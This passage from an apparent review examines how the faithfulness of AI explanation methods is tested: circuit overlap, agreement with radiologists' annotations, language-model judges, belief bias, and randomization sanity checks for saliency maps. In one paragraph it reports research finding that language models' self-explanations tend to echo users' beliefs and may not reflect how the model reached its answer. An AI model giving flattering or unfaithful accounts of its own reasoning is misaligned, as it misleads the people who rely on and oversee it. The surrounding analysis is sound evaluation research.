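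*Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) reports overlaps between circuits that one method found for different targets, all below 0.56. An overlap of 0.56 is larger than it sounds, because each circuit had 250 connections and two circuits with that overlap would share about 179 of them. The highest overlap was between two targets that largely coincide, so it may not be a concern. We have no results from a second method on the same targets for comparison.

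We also can't tell from the overlap between two circuits whether either is faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate overlap between circuits did not predict faithfulness. It also reports that on the names task, different combinations of method and metric found different parts of the known circuit, and none found all of it.

### Agreement from a shared error

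Sometimes agreement between results comes from the measurement procedure. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of a transformer to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary version with circuits from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped strongly, as if both versions used the same mechanism. But many heads had tied scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them were listed. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply.

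In the mosaic study, Fresz and colleagues also found that the scores of some saliency methods correlated almost perfectly across images of two breeds of mountain dog, chosen because they look alike. The correlated methods found the same images easier, but this was not evidence that any of them was right, since all the methods did badly on these images.

A simple model shows why more data of the same kind won't help. Suppose that a metric's score is the sum of three independent parts: how faithful the explanation is, an error that the metric shares with other metrics, and its own random noise. If the parts have the same sizes in two metrics, their correlation is:

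(variance from faithfulness + variance from shared error) / total variance

Two metrics will have a correlation of 0.60 if faithfulness accounts for 60% of the variance in each and they share no error, or if a shared error accounts for 60% and faithfulness for none. Scoring more explanations makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't show which case is true. Adding a third metric with the same error doesn't help either, because it would agree with the other two just as well in both cases.

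A researcher who suspects that the metrics' shared error is to give higher scores to explanations experts expect could also measure expert approval and check whether it correlates with the metrics. This works only if approval and faithfulness vary separately in the test cases. If every network tested relies on the lung, a map that marks the lung is both faithful and approved by radiologists, and a map that marks the corner of the X-ray is neither. A metric of faithfulness and a metric of expert approval would then give the same scores, however many networks were tested.

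## Comparisons with expert annotations and human judgments

Researchers often score an explanation by how closely it matches human annotations, such as a radiologist's outline of disease on an X-ray or the words a reader underlines as making a film review positive. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorts evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and lists plausibility and fidelity as separate qualities. A match with human annotations is direct evidence of plausibility, but whether it is also evidence of faithfulness depends on what else could have produced the match.

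### How to score a match

Suppose a film review has 20 words. An annotator marks four of them as the reasons for a positive verdict, and three of those four are among the explanation's top five words. The usual scores are:

- Precision, the share of the explanation's words that the annotator also marked: 3/5 = 0.60.
- Recall, the share of the annotator's words that the explanation found: 3/4 = 0.75.
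- F1, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall): 0.67.
- Intersection over union (IoU), the number of words that both marked divided by the number that either marked: 3/6 = 0.50. This is the Jaccard similarity that researchers also use for circuits.

These scores depend on how many words we take from the top of the explanation's ranking. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) computed precision, recall and F1 for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of words. In the invented review, the top 10% is two words, so recall can't exceed 0.50. The top 50% is ten words, so precision can't exceed 0.40. For IoU, Tropeano and colleagues took as many words as the annotators had marked. They also used the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers every cut-off.

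Human annotations are also an unreliable standard. Four annotators marked the texts in that study, including three texts from each of eight datasets that all four marked. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.66 on a set of easy science questions but only 0.29 to 0.41 on the other seven datasets. Three texts per dataset are too few for a precise estimate, but an explanation can't match all the annotators when they disagree.

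Some of this disagreement is legitimate. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give the example of hate speech, where annotators with different backgrounds may reach different verdicts for different reasons. Expertise also matters, since a doctor may find flaws in a medical explanation that impresses a patient. If researchers compare an explanation with only one person's annotations, a low score may just mean that the explanation is different but also reasonable.

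For images, researchers can compare a heat map with an expert's outline using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. They can also use the hit rate, or "pointing game", which measures how often the hottest point of the map falls inside the expert's outline. The two measures can disagree badly. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) show a heat map that has an IoU of 0.078 with the reference outline but counts as a hit, and a pair of outlines with an IoU of 0.682 that counts as a miss.

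### Heat maps against radiologists

Saporta and colleagues measured how closely saliency maps match a human expert's marks. They used CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and ten findings, including enlarged hearts, fluid around the lungs, and "support devices" such as tubes. They tested three saliency methods on three kinds of convolutional network, and four more on one of them, DenseNet-121. Each test used an ensemble of 30 networks.

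Two radiologists outlined the findings on the test images to create the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings and chose the single most representative point for each. Their agreement with the reference shows how closely we can expect one expert to match another. Saporta and colleagues turned the heat maps into outlines by keeping everything above a threshold that an algorithm chose for each finding. They compared the maps with the reference only where the network had correctly detected the finding, so that its missed diagnoses wouldn't count against the maps.

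Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but on average its IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate about 30% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, with an IoU 76% lower and a hit rate 66% lower. The network detected support devices with an AUC of 0.969, but the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 36% of the time.

Grad-CAM beat the second group of radiologists on two findings. For consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), its IoU was 56% higher than theirs. But it didn't significantly beat them on hit rate for any finding. Radiologists use some discretion over where a finding ends, and even their best average IoU, for enlarged hearts, was 0.720. A large, blurry map may happen to overlap well with a finding whose edges are unclear.

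Maps overlapped better with large findings and much worse with long or irregular ones, partly because of their low resolution. Grad-CAM produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was about 143 pixels across. A map could describe the network perfectly at that resolution and still fail to trace a thin tube.

Should we blame the network or the saliency method for the poor overlap? Saporta and colleagues imagine a model that looks in the right place, a model that doesn't, a method that shows where the model looks, and a method that doesn't. These are the possible combinations:

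| | Model uses the disease | Model uses something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method describes the model | Map marks the disease | Map marks something else |
| Method misdescribes the model | Map may mark anything | Map may mark anything, including the disease |

Poor overlap can come from every cell except the top left, so Saporta and colleagues conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to tell whether the model, the explanation method, or both failed. Their "nightmare scenario" is the bottom-left cell, where a hospital rejects a good model because of a bad explanation method. Good overlap is also ambiguous. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a sensible-looking map may mean that the model and the explanation are both right or both wrong, and they consider misplaced trust in a flawed model the more serious danger.

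### A follow-up at three sites

In 2026, Chapagai and colleagues used the same radiologist benchmark with networks they had trained on NIH X-rays. On 520 findings, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer. The radiologists' points fell inside it 88.8% of the time.

DenseNet-121 averages each feature map before its final layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging fault doesn't arise, and the misses can't come from dividing the score wrongly among locations in the last convolutional layer. A location in that layer can still carry information from a much larger part of the X-ray, so the maps don't show exactly which pixels mattered. But maps can evidently be accurate about that layer and still disagree with radiologists in about four cases out of ten.

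The study also gives some reason to doubt that a more accurate model will agree more with experts. On ten findings, DenseNet-121's average AUC was 0.829 on NIH images and 0.893 on images from two hospitals in Hanoi. But its hit rate across all the findings that radiologists had marked was 0.487 at the NIH and 0.327 in Hanoi. The two sites are hard to compare because they had different mixes of findings and Hanoi had better diagnostic labels. The mix matters a lot, since the hit rate was 0.964 for enlarged hearts at the NIH and 0.053 for thickened lung linings in Hanoi.

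Even if a plausible map isn't necessarily faithful, a doctor might hope that it is a sign of a correct prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested this with their score for how concentrated a map is on the chest. They asked how well the score separated DenseNet-121's correct flags from its false alarms:

| Site | AUC using the map's concentration on the chest | AUC using the network's confidence |
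| --- | --- | --- |
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the two American sites, the maps were no better than guessing. In Hanoi they helped somewhat, but the network's confidence helped more. Keeping only the half of the flags with the highest confidence would reduce the share of false alarms there from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would reduce it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, keeping the half with the most concentrated maps would increase the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

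This weakens a practical argument for plausible maps, at least when plausibility means only that the map highlights the chest (a radiologist looks at much more). This doesn't test faithfulness, because a map can accurately show why a network made a mistake.

### How much of the overlap is just anatomy

Diseases tend to appear in predictable places, so a map can score well without responding to the individual patient. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured this by drawing a box around the hot part of each map, then moving the box, without resizing it, to a shifted position, a random position or the centre of the image. For each finding, Qiu compared the original box with the best of the three controls.

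For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position succeeded on every image. Leaving out this finding lowered the average accuracy of class activation mapping (CAM), the simpler method that Grad-CAM generalizes, from 0.490 to 0.417. On the seven other findings in the NIH data, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the controls on two to four. On the data that Saporta and colleagues released, the two methods beat the controls on two of eight findings. Three radiologists did so on four to seven, which shows that the controls can be beaten, although the standard methods often fail to beat them.

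IoU also depends on the size of the box. The median CAM box was 5.92 times as large as the radiologist's. At that ratio, IoU can't exceed 1/5.92, or 0.17, even when the smaller box lies entirely inside the larger one. The median Grad-CAM box was 2.80 times as large, which limits IoU to 0.36. Drawing smaller boxes can therefore improve a method's score without revealing any more about the model.

Another problem with the NIH boxes is that each came from a single radiologist who had already seen a keyword for the finding, which software had extracted from the written report. The boxes therefore show where a radiologist would locate a finding after being told it is there, and locating it is a different task from deciding whether it is there.

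Qiu also made a map without using the classifier. A separate network, which had never seen a disease label, compared each patch of an X-ray with the same position in 1,000 other X-rays, and the map marked whatever was unusual. Its overlap with the radiologists' boxes was in the same range as that of the classifier's class activation map. Like the edge detector that Tomsett and colleagues used, this map contains no information about the classifier and so can't be a faithful explanation of it, but an overlap score doesn't distinguish it from a map that is faithful.

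Qiu then multiplied the two maps, so that a place had to be both unusual and important to the classifier to get a high value. In an exploratory comparison with equal-sized boxes, the combined map, called PACE, overlapped better with radiologists' annotations at strict thresholds in both datasets. But when Qiu hid parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's score changed, PACE matched those changes less well than either CAM or Grad-CAM, so the map that agreed more with radiologists was a worse description of the classifier.

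Qiu acknowledges two limits of this result. The NIH data have no separate validation boxes, so Qiu chose PACE's design using the same boxes later used to score it. PACE's advantage also depends on the rule for turning a map into a box. These limits mostly affect the claim that PACE is better at finding disease. Someone choosing a metric only needs to know that overlap and faithfulness can move in opposite directions.

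### When agreement with experts is evidence

Comparing explanations with expert judgments is still reasonable for some tasks, because there are few ways to do them correctly. If a network detects collapsed lungs accurately across many hospitals, scanners and patients, it probably uses some of the same signs as a radiologist. We should then expect a faithful map to mark those signs fairly often, and be suspicious of a method that never marked them.

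Suppose that the disease covers 8% of a typical X-ray. Here is how often three imaginary methods would put their hottest point on it:

| Method | Network relies on the disease in 90% of cases | Network relies on the disease in 50% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marks what the network used | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Marks a random place | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Marks what a radiologist would mark | 1.00 | 1.00 |

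In the first column, a hit is about 11 times as likely under the accurate method as under the random one (0.90/0.08), so expert agreement is quite good evidence that a map isn't noise. But a hit is slightly more likely under the method that imitates radiologists than under the accurate one, and in the second column it is much more likely. Testing more images won't help, because the imitating method will keep scoring higher.

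The argument from accuracy also needs separate evidence that the network relies on signs of the disease. Accuracy at the training hospitals isn't enough, since the pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on unbalanced data did well there but much worse in Indiana. Good results at new hospitals are better evidence, as long as the shortcuts that work at the training hospitals don't also work at the new ones.

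Another argument for plausibility is that people have to be able to use explanations. In *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, Nicolson (2024) studied sonographers who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images with help from an AI model. Explanations could reduce the sonographers' trust and performance when the model's reasons didn't match their own way of deciding. This gives designers of clinical tools a good reason to present explanations clearly and train users, or perhaps to build models that reason more like clinicians. But if the model relies on a metal token, a useful explanation still has to show the token clearly, even though no radiologist would have marked it.

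Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue against plausibility as a criterion for explanations in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*. For faithfulness, the faulty inference goes like this:

1. The model gives the same answer as the experts.
2. The explanation gives the same reasons as the experts.
3. Therefore the explanation gives the model's reasons.

Agreement with experts would show that an explanation is faithful if the model had the same reasons as the experts, but that is usually what we are using the explanation to find out. For the same reason, disagreement with experts doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. To support either conclusion, we need to know whether the explanation would have changed if the model had reached the same answer in another way.

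### When the judges are language models

Researchers now often replace human judges with language models, which are much cheaper. A recent example is *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025), which studies why language models "hallucinate", or make fluent but false statements. In one of its examples, someone in a forest sees a trunk and asks whether it is an automobile part, and the model answers yes. The paper's method, DST, draws a network of the concepts that were apparently active inside the model. According to the resulting explanation, the model did not use "forest" as context and chose the car meaning of "trunk".

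To compare DST with other methods, Bhatia and colleagues use a faithfulness metric with three components. One is whether the explanation names the words that influenced the answer. Another, "agreement with truth", is whether its logic is right. The third is whether it fits the model's own stated reasoning. On this metric DST did best, with an average of 0.71. They support the metric in three ways:

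| Check | Result | What it makes unlikely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five language models scored 100 explanations | Agreement among judges (kappa) of 0.85, correlation with the metric of 0.92 | The judges scored at random, or the metric has nothing to do with how readers see an explanation |
| Comparison with the model's chain of thought | Correlation of 0.89 | The explanations usually contradict the model's stated reasons |
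| Deliberately damaging a good explanation | Scores of 3.33, 0.0 and 4.35 out of 10 | The metric ignores one of its own components |

We would expect all three results if the metric measured plausibility. The judges saw the prompt, the answer, the explanation and sometimes the chain of thought, but nothing from inside the model, so they could only judge whether the explanation was a plausible account of the answer. Their instructions also described nearly the same criteria as the metric, so a high correlation shows that they applied the criteria similarly. Another version of the instructions gives up to four of the ten points for describing a plausible internal reason.

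The judges' agreement is better evidence of reliability than of validity. Two of the five were versions of Gemini, and all five learned from large amounts of human writing. If people tend to prefer explanations that mention the obvious clue, we would expect all five models to have learned that preference.

In one example, a prompt states that the capital of Chad has just been renamed Canberra and asks whether the capital is named Canberra. The model says no. The judges gave an explanation that appealed to real-world geography 2.15 out of 10, and Bhatia and colleagues take this as a sign of low faithfulness. But a model that ignored the prompt and relied on real-world geography would also say no, so the explanation may have accurately described the model's bad reasoning. A small, informal group of human judges also gave the explanation a low score (3.30).

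The damaged explanations raise a similar doubt. The one that scored zero wrongly described the model's answer as correct, but it also said that the model had ignored the context, which is presumably what happened. The metric apparently penalizes an explanation for a factual error about the forest even when it describes the model's behavior accurately.

The correlation of 0.89 with the chain of thought isn't an independent check, because the metric already includes fit with the model's stated reasoning. The correlation is still harder to dismiss, since the model wrote the chain of thought itself, but using it as evidence of faithfulness assumes that the stated reasoning is faithful. If the chain of thought and the explanation both name the clue a human reader would expect, they will agree whether or not the model used that clue.

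Bhatia and colleagues warn that DST's maps can create an illusion of understanding and advise readers to look for other evidence. A better test, consistent with the causal account of validity, would keep the explanation but replace the model with one that gives the same answer for a different, known reason, then check whether the scores change.

### What evaluators already believe

People accept invalid arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. For example, the argument "all mammals breathe air, and whales breathe air, so whales are mammals" has a true conclusion, but it is invalid because other animals breathe air too. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) applies this idea to explanations of AI models. An evaluator who thinks that "superb" should make a review positive may accept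 an explanation that marks "superb" without asking whether the model used it.

Even people with technical expertise can trust explanations too much. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur et al., 2020) describes data scientists who over-trusted the interpretability tools they used. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that people trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. They add that developers who evaluate their own systems are prone to confirmation bias.

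Beliefs can also make people reject explanations, as happened with the sonographers in Nicolson's study. They split into two groups over whether the explanations were useful, and an average rating would hide this kind of disagreement.

Researchers can reduce the problem by recording beliefs beforehand. Before seeing the heat map, each radiologist marks where the evidence for the finding should be. The researchers can then check whether ratings depend on faithfulness or only on a match with these marks. They need some cases in which they know what the model used, and the rates below are invented:

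| Share of maps that radiologists approve | Map matches the radiologist's marks | Map doesn't match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful map | 80% | 30% |
| Unfaithful map | 76% | 26% |

Suppose that 80% of the faithful maps match the radiologists' marks, but only 20% of the unfaithful ones do. Suppose also that the radiologists approve 80% of faithful maps that match their marks and 30% of those that don't, compared with 76% and 26% for unfaithful maps. Overall, they approve 70% of the faithful maps and 36% of the unfaithful ones. Most of this difference arises because faithful maps match the marks more often. Among maps that match equally well, faithfulness raises approval by only 4 percentage points, while a match raises it by 50. The radiologists' apparent skill at recognizing faithful maps would therefore largely disappear if most models in the next study relied on shortcuts.

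Placebo explanations are another useful control. A placebo looks like a real explanation but has no connection to the prediction, such as a heat map from a different patient's X-ray. If it increases trust as much as the real map does, the increase isn't evidence that users learned anything about the model. A placebo should resemble the real explanation in smoothness, size and colour, or people may reject it for looking odd. Random maps test only whether evaluators can recognize nonsense, so it is also worth including a placebo designed to mark what experts expect, to test whether evaluators can tell a faithful explanation from one that merely matches their beliefs.

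Researchers can also ask people to predict the model's outputs instead of rating its explanations. Evaluators see explanations for some inputs and then predict the model's output on new ones, while a control group does the same without explanations. If the explanations convey how the model works, the first group should predict better. An explanation can't score well on this test just because people find it convincing.

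Prior beliefs can still affect this test. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who knows the right answers can predict its outputs with 90% accuracy by assuming it is always right, without using the explanations. Explanations could improve their predictions only on the other 10%. If the researchers choose inputs so that the model is wrong on half of them, the same strategy is only 50% accurate, so explanations can improve predictions on many more inputs. The evaluators also shouldn't see an explanation for the input they are predicting, because it may give away the answer, as the highlighted punctuation would in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

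### Usefulness and the model's own explanations

Biessmann and Refiano (2021) report in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans In the Loop Are Not Correlated* that how useful people find an explanation method is not correlated with its scores on automatic metrics. This doesn't mean that either kind of metric is wrong, since an accurate list of 10,000 weights would be faithful but useless to most people. We would even want a faithfulness metric to be somewhat independent of usefulness, as long as other evidence showed that it measured faithfulness. Still, researchers can't use a successful user study to validate a faithfulness metric, or the reverse.

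The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is especially wide when language models explain their own answers. In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues describe these self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how it produced that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. Models tend to agree with their users, so the explanation may reflect what the user already believes. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

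The usual deletion tests may not work for language models. A model may give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, or change its answer when someone removes a comma. It may also still predict positive sentiment after every positive word has been deleted. Researchers would need to repeat each test and measure how much the answer varies after harmless edits. Otherwise, they could mistake ordinary instability for an effect of the deleted words.

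An explanation can be faithful even if hiding the words it names doesn't change the answer, because a word can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary. The film-review model, for example, needs either "superb" or "moving", so when a review contains both, hiding one doesn't change the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that an unchanged answer means the explanation is unfaithful, which would wrongly rule out a faithful explanation that names only one of the two words.

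Their main proposal is to judge self-explanations by actionability as well as faithfulness. An explanation is actionable if it helps people make informed decisions and act effectively. They write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also suggest treating self-explanations as arguments, whose value doesn't lie in revealing how the model reached its conclusion. For example, a model could list the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.

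These two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the uses of an explanation. A doctor can check a list of clinical evidence against the patient's records whether or not that evidence drove the model's answer. Faithfulness matters when someone uses the explanation to decide whether to trust the model on other patients, or to find out why it failed. Expert judgment is a sensible way to evaluate the list, but it can't settle either of those questions.

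## Randomization tests of saliency maps

Poolpol and colleagues point out that a heat map may overlap a lesion only because of the structure of the image or the preprocessing. One way to check is to destroy what the network has learned and draw the map again. If the map looks the same, it wasn't showing anything the network had learned.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into two tests. The first randomizes the network's weights:

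1. Draw a saliency map for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and draw the map for the same image again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left.
4. At each step, measure how similar the new map is to the original.

They also ran a version that randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others alone.

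The second test shuffles the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled 7. A new network with the same architecture then trains until its predictions match more than 95% of these labels. It can only do this by memorizing the images, and its accuracy on new images is no better than chance. Adebayo and colleagues compare its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if an explanation stays the same when diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random, it does not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

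They used four measures of similarity:

- Spearman correlation, which compares how the two maps rank the pixels.
- The same correlation after dropping the signs, so that strong evidence against a class ranks as high as strong evidence for it.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows.
- The correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of edges in each part of a map.

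The four average scores for gradient maps compared with pure noise were all within 0.002 of zero, so two maps don't get a high score by default.

### Which methods passed

The main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Adebayo and colleagues also used smaller networks that classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST), and they ran the label test only on these smaller networks.

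Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline image, usually a black one, to the real image, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Guided Backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map.

| Method | After randomizing weights | After shuffling labels | Verdict |
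| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks into more separate patches | Pass |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient × input | Signs change at once, outline of the object remains | Signs change, outline remains | Mixed |
| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map still marks most of the digit | Fail |

Guided Grad-CAM also failed. Grad-CAM's result is less clear than it appears in the table, because its SSIM scores were about as high as those of the two methods that failed.

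Adebayo and colleagues used Guided Backpropagation to produce a saliency map for a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. When they replaced the network's weights with random ones, the new map was almost indistinguishable from the original. A radiologist's approval of the original map would therefore be no evidence about what the trained network had learned.

### Comparison with an edge detector

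Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which ignores the network and so can't change in either test. This output closely resembled some saliency maps, most of all those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which failed the tests.

Comparing saliency maps with an edge detector's output is useful because the edge detector clearly doesn't explain the network, yet its pictures look like explanations. They outline objects, and people expect a classifier to rely on objects. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this resemblance invites confirmation bias.

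Adebayo and colleagues also worked out why a random network can act like an edge detector, using a simple network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine nearby results were positive. That pattern of positives, and therefore the gradient, stays the same across an even patch of sky but changes at an edge, so the outline appears whatever the filter's weights are. They suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

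Gradient × input has a simpler problem, which is that it multiplies the gradient by the image itself. When the gradient was replaced with random numbers, the structure of the input still dominated the result.

### The tests as discriminant evidence

Randomization tests are tests of discriminant validity, in Campbell and Fiske's terms. A saliency map is supposed to show what the network uses, but it might instead reflect the image or what a viewer expects to see, and neither of those changes when the network's trained weights are randomized.

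Here is an invented example with three methods and an edge detector. The scores are correlations between pairs of maps.

| Method | Same network, image with invisible noise added | Trained and fully random network | Trained network's map and edge detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Edge detector | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

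Method A passes because its maps stay the same when nothing important changes and differ when the network loses its training. Method B fails, and the last column suggests that it mostly marks edges. If B had scored 0.92 in the second column but only 0.10 in the last, it would still fail, but it might then be marking the centre of every image or the places where radiologists usually find disease.

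Method C's maps are mostly noise, because they change even when the network stays the same. A researcher who looked only at the second column would rank the method first, since it has the lowest score there. The second column can't be interpreted without the first, which checks reliability.

*GNN-VIEW* (2026) ran a similar comparison on a weather-forecasting network. It correlated the trained network's map with a random network's map, and each map with the input. For each forecast, it tried five sets of random weights and showed the one whose map was most like the trained network's, which made the test harder to pass. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input both did well.

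### Signs and black pixels

The mixed verdict on Integrated Gradients was disputed from the start. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues had reported that the method's maps hardly changed when the network was randomized. In *A Note About*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that this result came from how the researchers had processed the maps.

With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a value of zero, whatever the network's weights. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. If we rank pixels by absolute value, these zeros are the lowest values in the maps from both the trained and the randomized network, so the two rankings must agree on most of the image. Two maps with zeros in the same 80% of pixels and random positive values elsewhere would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.98.

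When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation between the original and randomized maps fell to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. It stayed there because the method multiplies by pixel brightness, which is the same in both maps. They multiplied digits by random numbers and got an average correlation of 0.42, so 0.4 is about as low as the score can go when signs are ignored. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero.

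So Integrated Gradients does respond to the weights, but the maps people see may not show it. Software often draws a map in a single colour that shows only the size of each value, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the outline of a bird was still visible in such maps after they randomized several blocks of the network. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that researchers need to draw the pictures more carefully.

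### When the right map wouldn't change

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a trained network and a random network both respond to the digit. A perfect method might then give similar maps for both networks and fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that ImageNet has a milder version of the problem, because its photographs usually show one object near the centre.

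They therefore propose averaging over several tasks. If S is the saliency map, x the image, M_t a network trained on task t and M′ a random network, the effect of training on the map is:

effect = sum over tasks t of [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

The original test uses only the natural task, where the difference may be small for an innocent reason. Yona and Greenfeld designed three tasks on which a trained network should rely on something different from a random one:

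- Half digits. They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete.
- Digits with shapes. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy.
- Pairs of photographs. They put two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The network got about 77% of new pairs right.

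On the half digits, Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. On the other two tasks, Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both marked the relevant object. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's maps marked the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both.

The images of digits with shapes are the best evidence, because the map changes when a different network is used on the same image, which could never happen with an edge detector. However, the evidence consists mainly of example pictures, and the tasks are easy. It refutes the claim that Guided Backpropagation never responds to the network, but it doesn't show that the method is safe to use on bone X-rays, where the maps for a trained and a random network looked the same. To trust those maps, we would have to believe that the random network used the same fine details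 of the bones as the trained one, which seems unlikely.

The same objection applies to the label test, which Yona and Greenfeld didn't study. A network that memorizes MNIST images can recognize them only by their digits, so an accurate map would still mark the digit.

### Problems with starting at the top

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network, scored poorly on tests that randomize the network's weights. But when the researchers blurred the parts of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that each method marked most highly, the network's confidence fell faster with Guided Backpropagation and these versions of LRP than with the gradient, gradient × input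 or Integrated Gradients.

They give two explanations. One is that SSIM rewards noise. For two patches A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the score is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy, so part of their good score may have nothing to do with the weights. This is the problem with method C in the invented example.

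The other explanation is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate map should leave the grass unmarked both before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose that two equally large groups of units feed into a random unit, and that every unit in the first group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the second. When the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's has at most about a 3% chance of being larger.

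Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer of such a network, its outputs for the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful map should not change completely either.

These arguments are convincing for partly randomized networks, but they don't explain the bone X-ray results, where all the weights were random. The blurring test also isn't neutral, as Binder and colleagues partly accept. Blurring removes edges, so a map that marks edges should pick the patches where blurring does the most damage. An edge detector might score quite well on this test, as one did on a deletion metric in Tomsett and colleagues' study.

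Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomization tests only to check whether a model's weights affect the saliency map, not to rank the methods that pass.

### Repairing the weight test

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), a workshop paper by Anna Hedström and colleagues, introduced two variants of the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) describes both in detail.

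The smooth version of the test reduces noise in the maps by adding slight random noise to the image 50 times and averaging the 50 resulting maps before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse on this version, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backpropagation scored about the same as before. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so this kind of noise seems to explain only a small part of the differences.

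The efficient version doesn't compare maps directly. It randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

The researchers compute the entropy by sorting a map's pixel values into 100 bins and measuring how evenly they spread across the bins. If the entropy rises from 2.0 to 2.5 after the network is randomized, the score is 0.25. The idea is that a random network has nothing definite to explain, so its maps should contain less structure. Pure noise scores near zero because its entropy is about the same before and after randomization.

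The bins in this version record the map's values but not where they are in the image. If all the heat in a map moved from the lung to the corner of an X-ray without changing the values, the score would be zero, even though the map now highlighted a different region. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a method ignores the network.

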